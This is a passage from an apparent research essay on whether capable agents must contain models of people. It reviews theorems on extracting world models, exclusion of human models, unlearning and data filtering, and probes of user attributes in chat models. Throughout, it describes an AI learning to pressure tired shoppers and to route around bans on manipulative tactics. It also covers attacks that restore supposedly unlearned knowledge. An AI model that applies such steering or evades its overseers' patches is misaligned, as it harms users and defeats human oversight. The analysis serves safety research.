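|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition of probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at *n* = 51 and 0.053 at *n* = 201. The result holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

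The proof gives a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp half the time, and that an observer who cannot see the lamp wants to learn this rate from the agent. The observer asks the agent to raise one hand and then press the button 100 times. If the agent raises its left hand, the lamp must light at most *k* times for it to succeed. If it raises its right hand, the lamp must light more than *k* times. The agent can't influence the lamp, so it can only use its skill to choose which hand to raise.

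The observer then repeats the question for *k* = 0, 1, 2, and so on. A competent agent raises its right hand when *k* is small and its left hand when *k* is large. It switches where the two alternatives are about equally likely, which here is at *k* = 50. The observer divides 50 by 100 and gets 0.5, without ever seeing anyone press the button. Each press uses two sub-goals (get to the button and press it, then get the required outcome) and raising the hand adds one more, so 100 presses make a goal of depth 201.

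An imperfect agent may sometimes choose the slightly worse alternative, so it may not switch at exactly the right point. With δ = 0.1, it can do this only if the worse alternative is at least 0.9 times as likely as the better one. At *k* = 49 the chances are 46% and 54%, a ratio of 0.85, so this agent must still switch at exactly 50. The bound of 0.053 is looser because it has to hold for every combination of P, *n* and δ.

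The bound stays useful even for agents that mostly fail. With δ = 0.9, an agent might achieve only a tenth of what is possible, but the error bound for the lamp falls to 0.053 at a depth of 1,801. The bound is less informative about rare events. At *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, the bound for a transition of probability 0.01 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. An agent could be this competent and still have almost no information about a reaction that one customer in a hundred has.

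Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recipe in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then queried them. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of *n*, where *n* is the greatest depth the agents could handle with a low average failure rate. For the agents with the most training, the error was 0.066 with queries of depth up to 10 and 0.031 with depth up to 200, after which it stopped falling. The recipe worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions.

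However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one fitted an explicit model to its experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that questioning can bring out a model an agent already has, but gives no evidence that an agent trained without one would develop it. Only the theorem supports that claim. The remaining error of 0.031 is probably the error in the agents' own models, which further questioning cannot remove.

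### Short-sighted agents

The bound is useless at *n* = 1, where the denominator is zero. To find out whether this is a flaw in the proof or a fact about short-sighted agents, Richens and colleagues considered an agent that is optimal at every goal it must reach in its next step but is not guaranteed to do well at longer ones. Theorem 2 shows that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any transition probability, which could take any value from 0 to 1.

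This agent only needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching the target, not how good that chance is. If every available button lights the lamp equally often, pressing any of them is optimal, whether the lamp lights always, half the time or never.

This supports designs that rely on myopia. If the designers score the shopping assistant only on its current reply, its policy can be perfectly competent without containing a model of the customer. But the assistant may still have learned a detailed human model from its training data, and whether training keeps it myopic is a separate dispute.

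Steering may also need much less than a world model. To be optimal at getting sales, a short-sighted assistant only has to rank showing a timer above not showing one, because the timer makes a sale more likely. That ranking reflects a fact about people, and it is enough to make the assistant use the timer. In the invented numbers used earlier, the timer raises the chance of a purchase by 15 percentage points with a rested user and by 24 with a tired one. The assistant would need to compare these gains only if it could show the timer once a day and had to choose when, which a short-sighted assistant never has to do. Being short-sighted therefore removes the need to learn when people are weakest, but not the incentive to use whatever works now.

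Neither theorem covers a single goal that may take many steps to reach, such as earning the one reward an assistant receives at the end of a long conversation. Depth counts sub-goals, not time, so "get this customer to buy eventually" has a depth of 1 even if it takes a month. Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at that depth, and Theorem 2 applies only to goals due at the next step.

### When the environment contains people

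The theorem covers people only if they are part of the environment, as they clearly are for the shopping assistant. The state would include the user's mood and tiredness, and the transition probabilities would include facts such as "a tired user who sees the timer buys with probability 0.62." If the assistant met all the theorem's conditions in this environment, its policy would contain an implicit human model, even if the designers had excluded one.

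The result depends most on the assistant's competence. To recover the figure of 0.62, an observer would have to ask the assistant to choose between "at most 62 sales in 100 attempts on this tired user" and "more than 62", and the assistant would have to be good at goals like this. Shopping assistants aren't trained for that, but the assistant doesn't need to be good at every possible goal, since the proof uses only a small family of goals for each transition. Later work weakens the requirement further. A goal in the original proof can have about 10²⁹ alternatives, because each order in which the lamp can light 50 times in 100 presses is a separate way to succeed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) replaces these goals with ones that have just two alternatives, such as "the lamp lights twice in a row" or "the lamp stays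 dark three times in a row". The error in the recovered probabilities then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

But the agent must still be competent at goals that test the transition in question. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is competent only in some parts of its environment, one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same policy looks just as good, so the policy does not identify the true model. The paper suggests that general agents are typically near-optimal only at bottlenecks, the few transitions on which success depends, and that the model can be recovered accurately there. If this carries over to a shop, competence would require the agent to model the moment of purchase, but its model could leave out how customers feel the next morning.

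*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. It proves that an agent which can fulfil such requests across tasks must have a partial world model, covering the combinations of situation and action that serve those requests. The experiments involve robots moving objects on a table rather than interactions with people, but the result suggests why a general chat assistant is harder to keep free of human models than a kettle recommender. People ask chat assistants to write sales emails, prepare them for a pay negotiation and calm an angry customer. A system that does all this well can achieve goals that depend on how people respond, which is close to the theorem's condition.

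However, applying the theorem to the separation is somewhat circular. Goals that depend on people are mostly goals of getting people to do things, so an agent that meets the competence condition can already steer people when asked. The theorem implies that such an agent has a model of people. The theorem does not support the opposite inference, from being good at interpreting people to steering them.

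The remaining conditions fit people badly. The proof relies on returning to exactly the same state many times, and a customer who has seen the timer 99 times will not react to it as they did at first. We could include the customer's memory in the state, but then the customer never returns to an earlier state, so the assumption that every state is reachable from every other fails. The later papers keep this assumption, and I am not aware of any fix in them.

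### Hidden states and average performance

The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but no assistant can see a customer's tiredness directly. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Two of the 2026 papers address that question, and their results have different consequences for the shopping assistant.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that make some of their choices at random. Randomness loosens the bound, which for the lamp, at a depth of 201 and δ = 0.1, rises from about 0.053 to 0.079. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent can always get at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin between the two alternatives, and nothing can be learned from choices made that way.

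The extension to hidden states works because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true state of the environment, whether or not the agent can see it. The agent can wander at random until it happens to have pressed the button often enough, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. As before, only the first choice requires knowledge. "Sell to a tired user" is a goal of this type, but a shop's objective normally counts sales, which are visible. Cifuentes points out that when goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden workings at all. The extreme case is an environment in which every state looks the same. So the extension does not show that an assistant must learn about tiredness it cannot observe to make sales.

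Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to such a result. Where Richens and colleagues require a limited failure rate on every goal, Nayebi requires it only on average over a set of tests. Each test is a bet: given what has happened so far and a planned series of actions, the agent commits itself to one of two outcomes. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent puts probability *w* on the worse one, its failure rate on that bet is

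δ = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

A low failure rate therefore keeps *w*, the probability the agent puts on the worse bet, small wherever the other bet is clearly better. If the better bet wins 75% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 5% has a *w* of at most 7.5%. The bets concern one customer at one moment, so the customer never has to return to an earlier state.

Suppose two customers send the same latest message, but one is tired and the other is rested, and the assistant must bet on whether each will buy if it shows the timer. The tired customer buys with probability 0.62 and the rested one with probability 0.27, so the assistant should bet on a purchase only for the tired customer. If its memory is the same in both sessions, it has to make the same bet on both. Its best option is then to bet against a purchase each time, which is right for the rested customer but wins only 38% of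 the time with the tired one, instead of the possible 62%. Relative to the best possible win rate, that is a shortfall of 39% on the tired customer and none on the rested one, or about 19% on average. An assistant that does better must be keeping something in memory that differs between tired and rested customers, even if nobody has given it an estimate of tiredness or labeled what it stores as one.

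Nayebi's result goes further than the theorem of Richens and colleagues. In Nayebi's setting, the agent's past affects its bets only through its memory, so the distinction must exist inside the agent and affect what it does. The human model can therefore be read, at least in principle.

The result depends heavily on which bets the agent faces, however, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Without the timer, the tired customer buys with probability 0.38 and the rested one with probability 0.12. Betting against a purchase is right for both, so the assistant can ignore tiredness without doing worse. In this example, the assistant needs to track tiredness only once it has a tool that works better on tired people. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect agent's choices among such bets do not, in general, reveal the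 underlying probabilities. Recovering them requires offering each bet against lotteries with known odds. A lottery that wins 25% of the time would separate these two customers, because it is worth more than a bet on the rested one buying and less than a bet on the tired one buying.

### Having a model and using it

None of these theorems shows that an agent exploits its world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that this theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents its model internally.

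Richens and colleagues observe that an accurate world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment. A capable assistant whose objective excludes steering may therefore already have most of what it would need to steer. A small implementation mistake of the kind that worried Kumar and Garrabrant would then be more dangerous, because the system would have little left to learn.

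Designers could also use the theorem, as Richens and colleagues suggest, to extract world models from capable agents and check the agents' plans. This requires access only to the agents' choices, not their weights. The number of questions is a serious obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. For goals with 100 attempts, an observer would need seven questions per probability, each halving the range of *k*, or 14,000 in total. An environment that includes a person has far more than 20 states.

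The extracted model would also lack information that the designers need for the path-specific objective, namely what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action, as in the example of the buying guide. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of how an environment responds to each action does not, in general, determine this. Choosing the best moment for a timer requires only the probability of a sale after each available action, which is the part of the model that competence can force a system to learn.

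## Withholding knowledge of people from a system

Designers could also build a system that never acquires a human model, not even for interpretation. This might work for a system that proves theorems or designs turbines, but not for the shopping assistant, which has to guess what a particular customer wants. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in 2019 that AI safety researchers should put more effort into such systems, though they did not consider their arguments decisive.

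### The case for leaving people out

They illustrate their worry about audits, seen earlier in the transit network example, by comparing a system that has a human model to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers. The student's mark reflects skill at passing tests more than knowledge of the subject, and the gap between the two grows as the marks rise.

Leaving out the human model makes the audit more independent, but not fully independent. If the designers reject a strange transit plan, debug the system and try again, they gradually select for systems whose plans they accept. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They regard it as a weaker pressure than training because it acts less often.

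Their argument about bugs rests on *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a system's knowledge reveals little about human preferences, a bug in its code is less likely to produce behaviour that depends on those preferences. Suppose a sign error makes a system minimize what it should maximize. A puzzle-solver with this bug avoids solving puzzles, while a system with an accurate model of what people value pursues whatever they value least. Even without bugs, a system that pursues people's values gives hostile outsiders something to threaten.

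Two further risks depend on how closely the model resembles a person. A detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences and suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a simulation *mind crime*. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might also come to contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

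They concede several difficulties. It isn't clear how to use such a system well. Someone with a superhuman theorem prover, for example, would still have to express a better future as theorems. Developers increasingly want to give machines vague tasks and let them work out the details, and nobody knows how to automate that step without modelling people. For some jobs, the best-performing system may be one that copies human thinking, which would contain a lot of information about human preferences.

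The remaining difficulty is that tasks carry traces of the people who set them. A transit system is for passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI systems in computer-generated worlds, which contain fewer such traces than text and video made by people.

### Oversight also teaches a system about people

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that avoiding human models necessarily greatly reduces performance. He measured information in bits, each of which halves the set of ways a system could behave, so ten bits narrow 1,024 possible behaviours to one. Picking out the behaviour people want takes many bits, and a general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few. A system with enough bits to be very useful therefore understands people well, wherever the bits came from. Shah thought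 research on avoiding human models would matter mainly if a single developer, or a well-coordinated world, could do without the most useful systems.

Garrabrant and Shah debated the question in February 2021. Shah's main claim was that the amount of human modelling depends primarily on the task, so a system for solving physics problems needs little and a marketing system needs a lot, whichever training method the developers use. Garrabrant replied that some safety methods add human modelling of their own. Examples are iterated amplification, in which a system learns from people who break hard questions into easier ones, and debate, in which systems argue in front of a human judge. In both, people check how the system reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

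Shah accepted this and generalized it. Developers can often judge results by criteria that have little to do with people, such as whether a predicted measurement was correct. But there seems to be no human-independent way to judge the reasoning behind a result, so feedback on reasoning contains information about the people who give it, and the system will learn that information. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted making up, and might add 1% in a sales or marketing system.

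Designers of a physics system therefore face a trade-off. Supervising its reasoning teaches it about its supervisors. If they reward only results, it learns less about people, but it may reach its answers in ways that people find alien and hard to check.

Since 2019, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had shifted to what an overseer can detect. He thought that with decades of work, we might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that models its overseers does so to manipulate or help them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He thought the approach based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the one without human models. Garrabrant was unsure which was riskier and wanted people to work on both.

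Shah also objected that a capable enough system might learn about people on its own. A physics system slightly more capable than people probably could not deceive them successfully, because it would know too little about them. A vastly more capable one, if it had goals, would have a reason to acquire resources and therefore to study the outside world, including people. It could do so quickly, and its developers would not have trained it to help people. This argument assumes that the system has goals beyond its physics problems, which Shah thought worth worrying about but did not take for granted.

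### Allowing only crude models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, proposed allowing simple models of people and ruling out detailed ones. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, describes an AI that models minds only through an approved class of simple models. A *genie*, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about people's inner mental lives. The hope is that such a system could still master physical technology while knowing too little about its programmers to deceive or manipulate them.

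The system would need to reliably recognize whenever it was modelling a person, including when it modelled something that people only partly affect. For example, a good model of road traffic has to predict drivers, and a good model of electricity demand has to predict when people cook and go to bed. In another version of the design, human monitors approve each new subject before the system may model it. According to the entry, the monitors would have to be constantly vigilant, especially if the system tried to open a new human-related subject every second.

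Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, doubted in a comment on Arbital that withholding knowledge of people was worth thinking about yet. He wrote that he would be shocked if developers gave up so much ability for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its developers could mostly control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a system would have a deep fault that would probably cause trouble in another way. This objection is strong if developers would notice the fault. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs concerns faults that developers don't notice, and then it still helps if the system knows less about people.

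### Why patches fail

Designers who cannot exclude human models might forbid particular uses of them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this is likely to fail. If designers penalize the action a system rates highest, the system moves to the best remaining action, which is often a similar one that just escapes the penalty.

In the entry's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so they penalize that. It switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and later to an advertising campaign for it. Each patch works until the system can consider more options. Similarly, if countdown timers were banned, the shopping assistant might announce that only two kettles remain, and if that were banned too, it might mention that three other shoppers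 are looking at the same kettle.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever satisfies its criterion. The options must be too varied for the designers to list everything similar to what they forbid, though they could do so in noughts and crosses. The designers must also be unable to define exactly what they want. This last condition fails in chess, where the options are numerous but the rules define a win.

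Christiano agreed that such designs would fail but did not expect reasonable people to build them. The exchange that followed showed that the underlying disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will search a rich space of options for the highest-scoring one.

Arbital suggests giving the system a list of permitted strategies rather than forbidden ones. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* instead considers a system that sees many example patches and infers the restrictions that people would want next. It asks whether a system could do this without learning to manipulate the human. Either way, this remedy requires a model of the people who write the patches. A comment on the post gives a real case of the original problem. After changes to the rules of a naval wargame, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko repeatedly found nearby strategies that the new rules allowed.

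Training is a search for whatever improves the objective. If designers delete the best predictor of what shoppers do, training will favour the next best one. The argument about forbidden actions therefore also applies to withheld knowledge.

### Rebuilding a deleted variable

A variable is *redundant* if other variables together predict it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, notes that most facts are linked to many others, and asks how we could build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. He expects many simple attempts to produce an AI with something that plays the role of a model of the basement without technically being one, because this would improve its other predictions.

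Suppose half of the shopping assistant's users are tired, and the designers delete the tiredness estimate, the time of day, the session lengths and the typing errors. Eleven weak clues remain, such as skipped reviews and one-word searches. Each clue correctly indicates whether a user is tired 70% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. A majority vote of all eleven is right 92% of the time. If the designers then find and delete eight of these clues, a majority vote of the remaining three is still right 78% of the time. These numbers are invented, and eleven real clues would usually reveal less because they overlap.

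The assistant can learn to combine the clues even if nobody tells it which users were tired. In the earlier example, without a timer, a tired user has a 38% chance of buying and a rested one 12%. An assistant that cannot tell them apart can at best predict 25% for everyone. If it counts all eleven clues, it can predict 36% for users who seem tired and 14% for the rest. Training it to predict sales therefore rewards it for counting the clues, and this count is in effect an estimate of tiredness.

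The assistant can also use the estimate to choose whom to pressure. Showing the timer to users at random raises the chance of a sale by about 20 percentage points. Showing it only to users who seem tired raises the chance by 22 points with three clues and 24 with eleven. Deleting eight of the eleven clues removes only about a third of the benefit of choosing whom to pressure.

Yudkowsky adds that an exclusion may not have to be perfect, since some level of ignorance would be good enough for most practical purposes. Designers could accept somewhat worse predictions elsewhere to achieve this, but they would still need to know how much of the excluded knowledge the system can reconstruct.

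### Inferring facts that no document states

The basement argument assumes that training can collect clues from many separate places. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do this, because developers might censor a dangerous fact from the training data but leave hints to it scattered across many documents.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a narrow dataset of about 25,000 examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 km away. The five unnamed places were real cities, but no example identified them. When asked which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, although their fine-tuning had not included that question.

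The models seem to have inferred the cities during training. A model without this training essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead.

In another task, which used noisy clues, each model saw only the results of individual coin flips, and the researchers tested whether it could tell if the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were not very accurate, but they tended toward the correct coin. The researchers could use the probabilities the models gave to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

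These results show that the ability exists, but not that it would defeat a real attempt at censorship. Treutlein and colleagues built special datasets with thousands of relevant examples, whereas hints in ordinary text are rarer and mixed with irrelevant material. The models had also learned about Paris in their original training, so they only had to work out that a new label referred to it. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but the models may differ in more than size.

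The effect extends beyond cities and coins. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups it with a finding that language models can describe a behaviour they were fine-tuned to display.

### Deleting knowledge after training

*Unlearning* methods are meant to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether these methods erase information or only make it harder to access.

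"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, using facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. The first method trains the model to give the facts lower probability, the second disrupts its internal activations when the topic comes up, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The paper then retrains the model on 628 of the facts and tests it on 157 others. Since the retrained facts don't help the model guess the others, any accuracy that returns must come from information still in the weights.

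For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the untouched model scored after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden these facts rather than erased them. Invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before, were easier to erase, and two of the three methods brought the figure for them below 35%.

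A language model's knowledge of people comes mostly from its original training, so the 88% is the more relevant figure. Deeb and Roger retrained the model deliberately, as an attacker would. But if unlearning only hides a model's knowledge of persuasion, further training to increase sales might unintentionally bring some of it back.

### Filtering before training

Filtering the data before training held up much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted some of the models to lack knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

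Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strictest version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

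The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. One likely reason is that an unlearned model still contains the knowledge, so retraining only has to uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to be taught the subject. The attacks used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so they don't show what a much longer effort would achieve.

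The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

### From facts about viruses to knowledge of people

The biology filter could rely on specialist vocabulary. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training passed because they contained too few of the listed terms. Knowledge of people has no such vocabulary. Novels, apologies and complaints about late deliveries all show how people react, and even a kettle manual reflects what its author expected readers to get wrong. A filter that removed every document of this kind would remove nearly all human writing. Research on chat systems has found that language models trained on this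 writing can form models of the people they talk to.

The unlearning results probably also understate the difficulty. Deeb and Roger mention knowledge of how to manipulate people among the things developers might want to remove, but their test works only for facts that are independent of one another. They say it cannot measure the removal of a capability such as coding. Predicting people is also a capability, and knowing one part of it helps a model infer others. Even if a method really erased what a model had learned about fatigue, the model could probably work out much of it again from what it knows about illness, boredom and long journeys.

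The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found with information in the prompt also matters more for a shopping assistant than for a model of biology, because customers reveal something about themselves in every message, whereas someone has to supply the missing biology.

Developers could still filter out documents that directly teach how to steer people, such as sales-training manuals and guides to pressure tactics. These are easier to recognize, and removing them would probably do little damage to the assistant's general abilities. The assistant would lose some ready-made techniques but keep most of its ability to predict people's reactions, and a capable optimizer could use that ability to rediscover the techniques. None of these experiments measures how much the filtering would slow the optimizer down.

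Training only in computer-generated worlds, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, would avoid most of these problems at first. However, the system would know too little about people to give less weight to a tired customer's late-night purchase. If its developers then trained it to do well at a wide range of tasks that depend on how people respond, it would have to learn about people from experience, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests.

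## Networks that share weights between inferring and acting

Designers who accept that the shopping assistant will learn about people still have to decide how to connect the part that interprets the user to the part that acts. Building both as one neural network takes the least computation. Its early layers, called the *trunk*, turn the raw session (searches, clicks, time of day) into a list of numbers called features. Two small output parts, called *heads*, use these features. The inference head estimates how tired the user is, and the policy head chooses what to show. Features that help with one task often help with the other.

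The designers train the whole network to lower a combined loss:

L = L_policy + λ · L_inference

L_policy is minus the expected reward, so lowering it raises that reward. L_inference measures the errors in the tiredness estimates, which the designers might check by briefly surveying some users about how they feel. It is an *auxiliary loss*, a training target added to the main one, and λ sets how much it counts.

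Each head's weights affect only one of the two terms, but the trunk's weights affect both, so training moves the trunk along the sum of two gradients. Sharing the trunk allows leakage in both directions, since the policy head can use any feature that the inference loss has put into the trunk, and the reward can change the trunk and therefore the human model.

### The policy head uses what inference learned

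Suppose the assistant can offer the user an extended warranty. An offer earns 10 if the user accepts, and loses 5 in goodwill either way. Half the users are tired. Tired users accept with probability 0.8 and rested users with probability 0.3, so an offer is worth on average 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 with a tired user and 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −2 with a rested one.

| Policy | Earned per tired user | Earned per rested user | Average per user |
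|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to everybody | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Offer only to tired users | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A policy with no information about tiredness has to treat all users alike, so it can earn at most 0.5 per user. A policy that reads the tiredness feature can earn 1.5. This difference of 1 per user pushes the policy head to read the feature.

We can also work out how strongly training pushes in that direction. Let *z* be the trunk's tiredness feature, equal to +1 for a tired user and −1 for a rested one. Suppose the policy head makes an offer with probability σ(*b* + *wz*), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, *b* is the general readiness to make offers and *w* is the weight on tiredness. Training starts with both at zero, so the assistant makes offers to a random half of its users. At that point, expected reward rises at a rate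 of 0.125 as *b* increases and 0.625 as *w* increases, so the first training step changes *w* five times as much as *b*. Raising *b* increases offers to everyone, which gains money on tired users but loses some of it on rested ones. Raising *w* gains on both groups because it increases offers to tired users and reduces offers to rested ones.

The feature doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right about a fraction *q* of users, the policy that follows it earns 2.5*q* − 1 per user, which beats offering to everybody once *q* exceeds 0.6. The eleven weak clues from the earlier example identify tired users 92% of the time, so the policy would earn 1.3 per user. With three clues and 78% accuracy, it would still earn about 0.95.

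Reward alone could build such a feature, but it might take a long time to start. The reward's gradient on the trunk weights that build the feature is proportional to *w*, and its gradient on *w* is proportional to how strongly the trunk expresses the feature. If *w* and the feature's strength are both close to zero, neither changes much. The auxiliary loss removes this obstacle by building the feature whether or not the policy uses it. An inference head that is harmless in itself can therefore speed up the learning of a steering policy.

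### Chat models contain readable estimates of their users

Chat models don't usually have a head that estimates tiredness, but they share weights even more thoroughly than the shopping assistant does. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing, which favours features that describe the writer. They then train the same weights to produce replies that score well. Several groups have used probes to look for features that describe the user.

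Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of LLaMa2Chat's activations, to identify the user's category. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of conversations not used in training, depending on the attribute. Accuracy generally rose in the later layers, which suggests that the probes were not simply picking up words from the raw text.

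To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shifted its activations along a probe's direction while it answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and judged, for example, which suited an older adult and which an adolescent. Its judgments matched the edits in 93% to 100% of cases, where guessing would give about half. In one case, the model had listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted its activations toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights existed.

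The success rates of 93% to 100% came from a second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues trained on the activations at the end of the user's last message. The probes that read the attributes most accurately changed the answers in only 80% to 93% of cases, so a direction can track an attribute closely without being the one that most affects the reply.

Synthetic conversations are a weak point of this method. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) probed models at four points in synthetic conversations, from the user's introduction to six rounds later. Some introductions included explicit demographic information and others did not. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes in the same style on messages with explicit cues about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on conversations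 without planted cues.

Holmov and colleagues started instead from the model's own answers about the user. They gave three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, a conversation and asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. The attribute closest to tiredness is the user's apparent emotional state, with options such as neutral, stressed and sad. They used one learned map to compress the model's activations for the conversation into 128 numbers, and a second to add these to the activations of a copy that received only the question. They trained both maps until the copy gave the same answers as the original. Since the copy never received the conversation, the 128 numbers had to contain all the information about the user that it needed to answer.

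Editing those numbers flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for an edit of the same size based on the raw activations and 13% for a random edit. The edits were not very precise, since they also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. They also changed free text, such as which film the model recommended, and changing the model's estimate of the user's intentions affected which requests it declined. With Qwen3-8B, the advantage over edits based on the raw activations was only 13 percentage points, and random edits flipped 27% of its answers.

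These tests require intervening in the network. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked whether ordinary differences between conversations have similar effects. They wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in small cues, such as slang or a mention of a holiday, and asked five models to recommend films. In some conditions, the more the cues changed the activations, the more the recommendations changed, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Where the recommendations barely changed, the correlation was weak.

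They then removed the direction associated with a cue from three of the models. This significantly reduced the content associated with that cue in 7 of 18 settings, and in 3 of those it left the effect of a second cue unchanged. By another measure, removing the direction worked up to nine times as well on one model as instructing it to ignore demographics. On another model, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way. So the shopping assistant's designers could not rely on a prompt telling it to disregard tiredness.

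Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models infer who the user is, because a cue also introduces a topic, and a film on that topic may just be a natural continuation. Holmov and colleagues have a related limitation, because their method finds only the attributes they chose to ask about.

Under the four grades of rediscovery, these estimates are readable and, for at least some attributes, active. The experiments do not show that they are exploited, because nobody measured whether the changed answers earned the models any reward. But an active estimate already affects which reply the model chooses, so training on sales would only have to adjust that effect.

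### Reward changes the human model

Leakage in the backward direction affects the tiredness estimate. Suppose some users are rested but so afraid of missing a bargain that they accept offers as often as tired users do. The survey correctly records them as rested. Suppose also that the trunk has room for only one number, *p*. The inference head outputs *p* as the probability that the user is tired, and the policy head makes an offer with probability *p*.

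The expected reward from one of these anxious users is 3*p*, since an offer to them is worth 3. The standard penalty for giving probability *p* to something false is −log(1 − *p*). The combined loss is therefore

−3*p* − λ · log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 1 − λ/3 as long as λ is below 3. With λ = 1, the network settles on a 67% probability that these users are tired, although the survey always records them as rested. With λ = 2, it settles on 33%. Only when λ reaches 3 does the estimate fall to zero.

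The number now measures something closer to "will accept an offer" than "is tired". This also makes the assistant worse at interpreting people, because it will give too little weight to purchases that an alert but anxious user has thought through.

A larger trunk could avoid the compromise by storing tiredness and susceptibility as separate features. The inference head would then stay accurate, so testing its accuracy would not reveal that training on the reward had also produced a second human model, which the designers never asked for. This second model would represent who gives in to offers.

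The same kind of spillover can occur in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One set of weights produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training that scores only the answer can also change the reasoning.

### What a stop-gradient blocks

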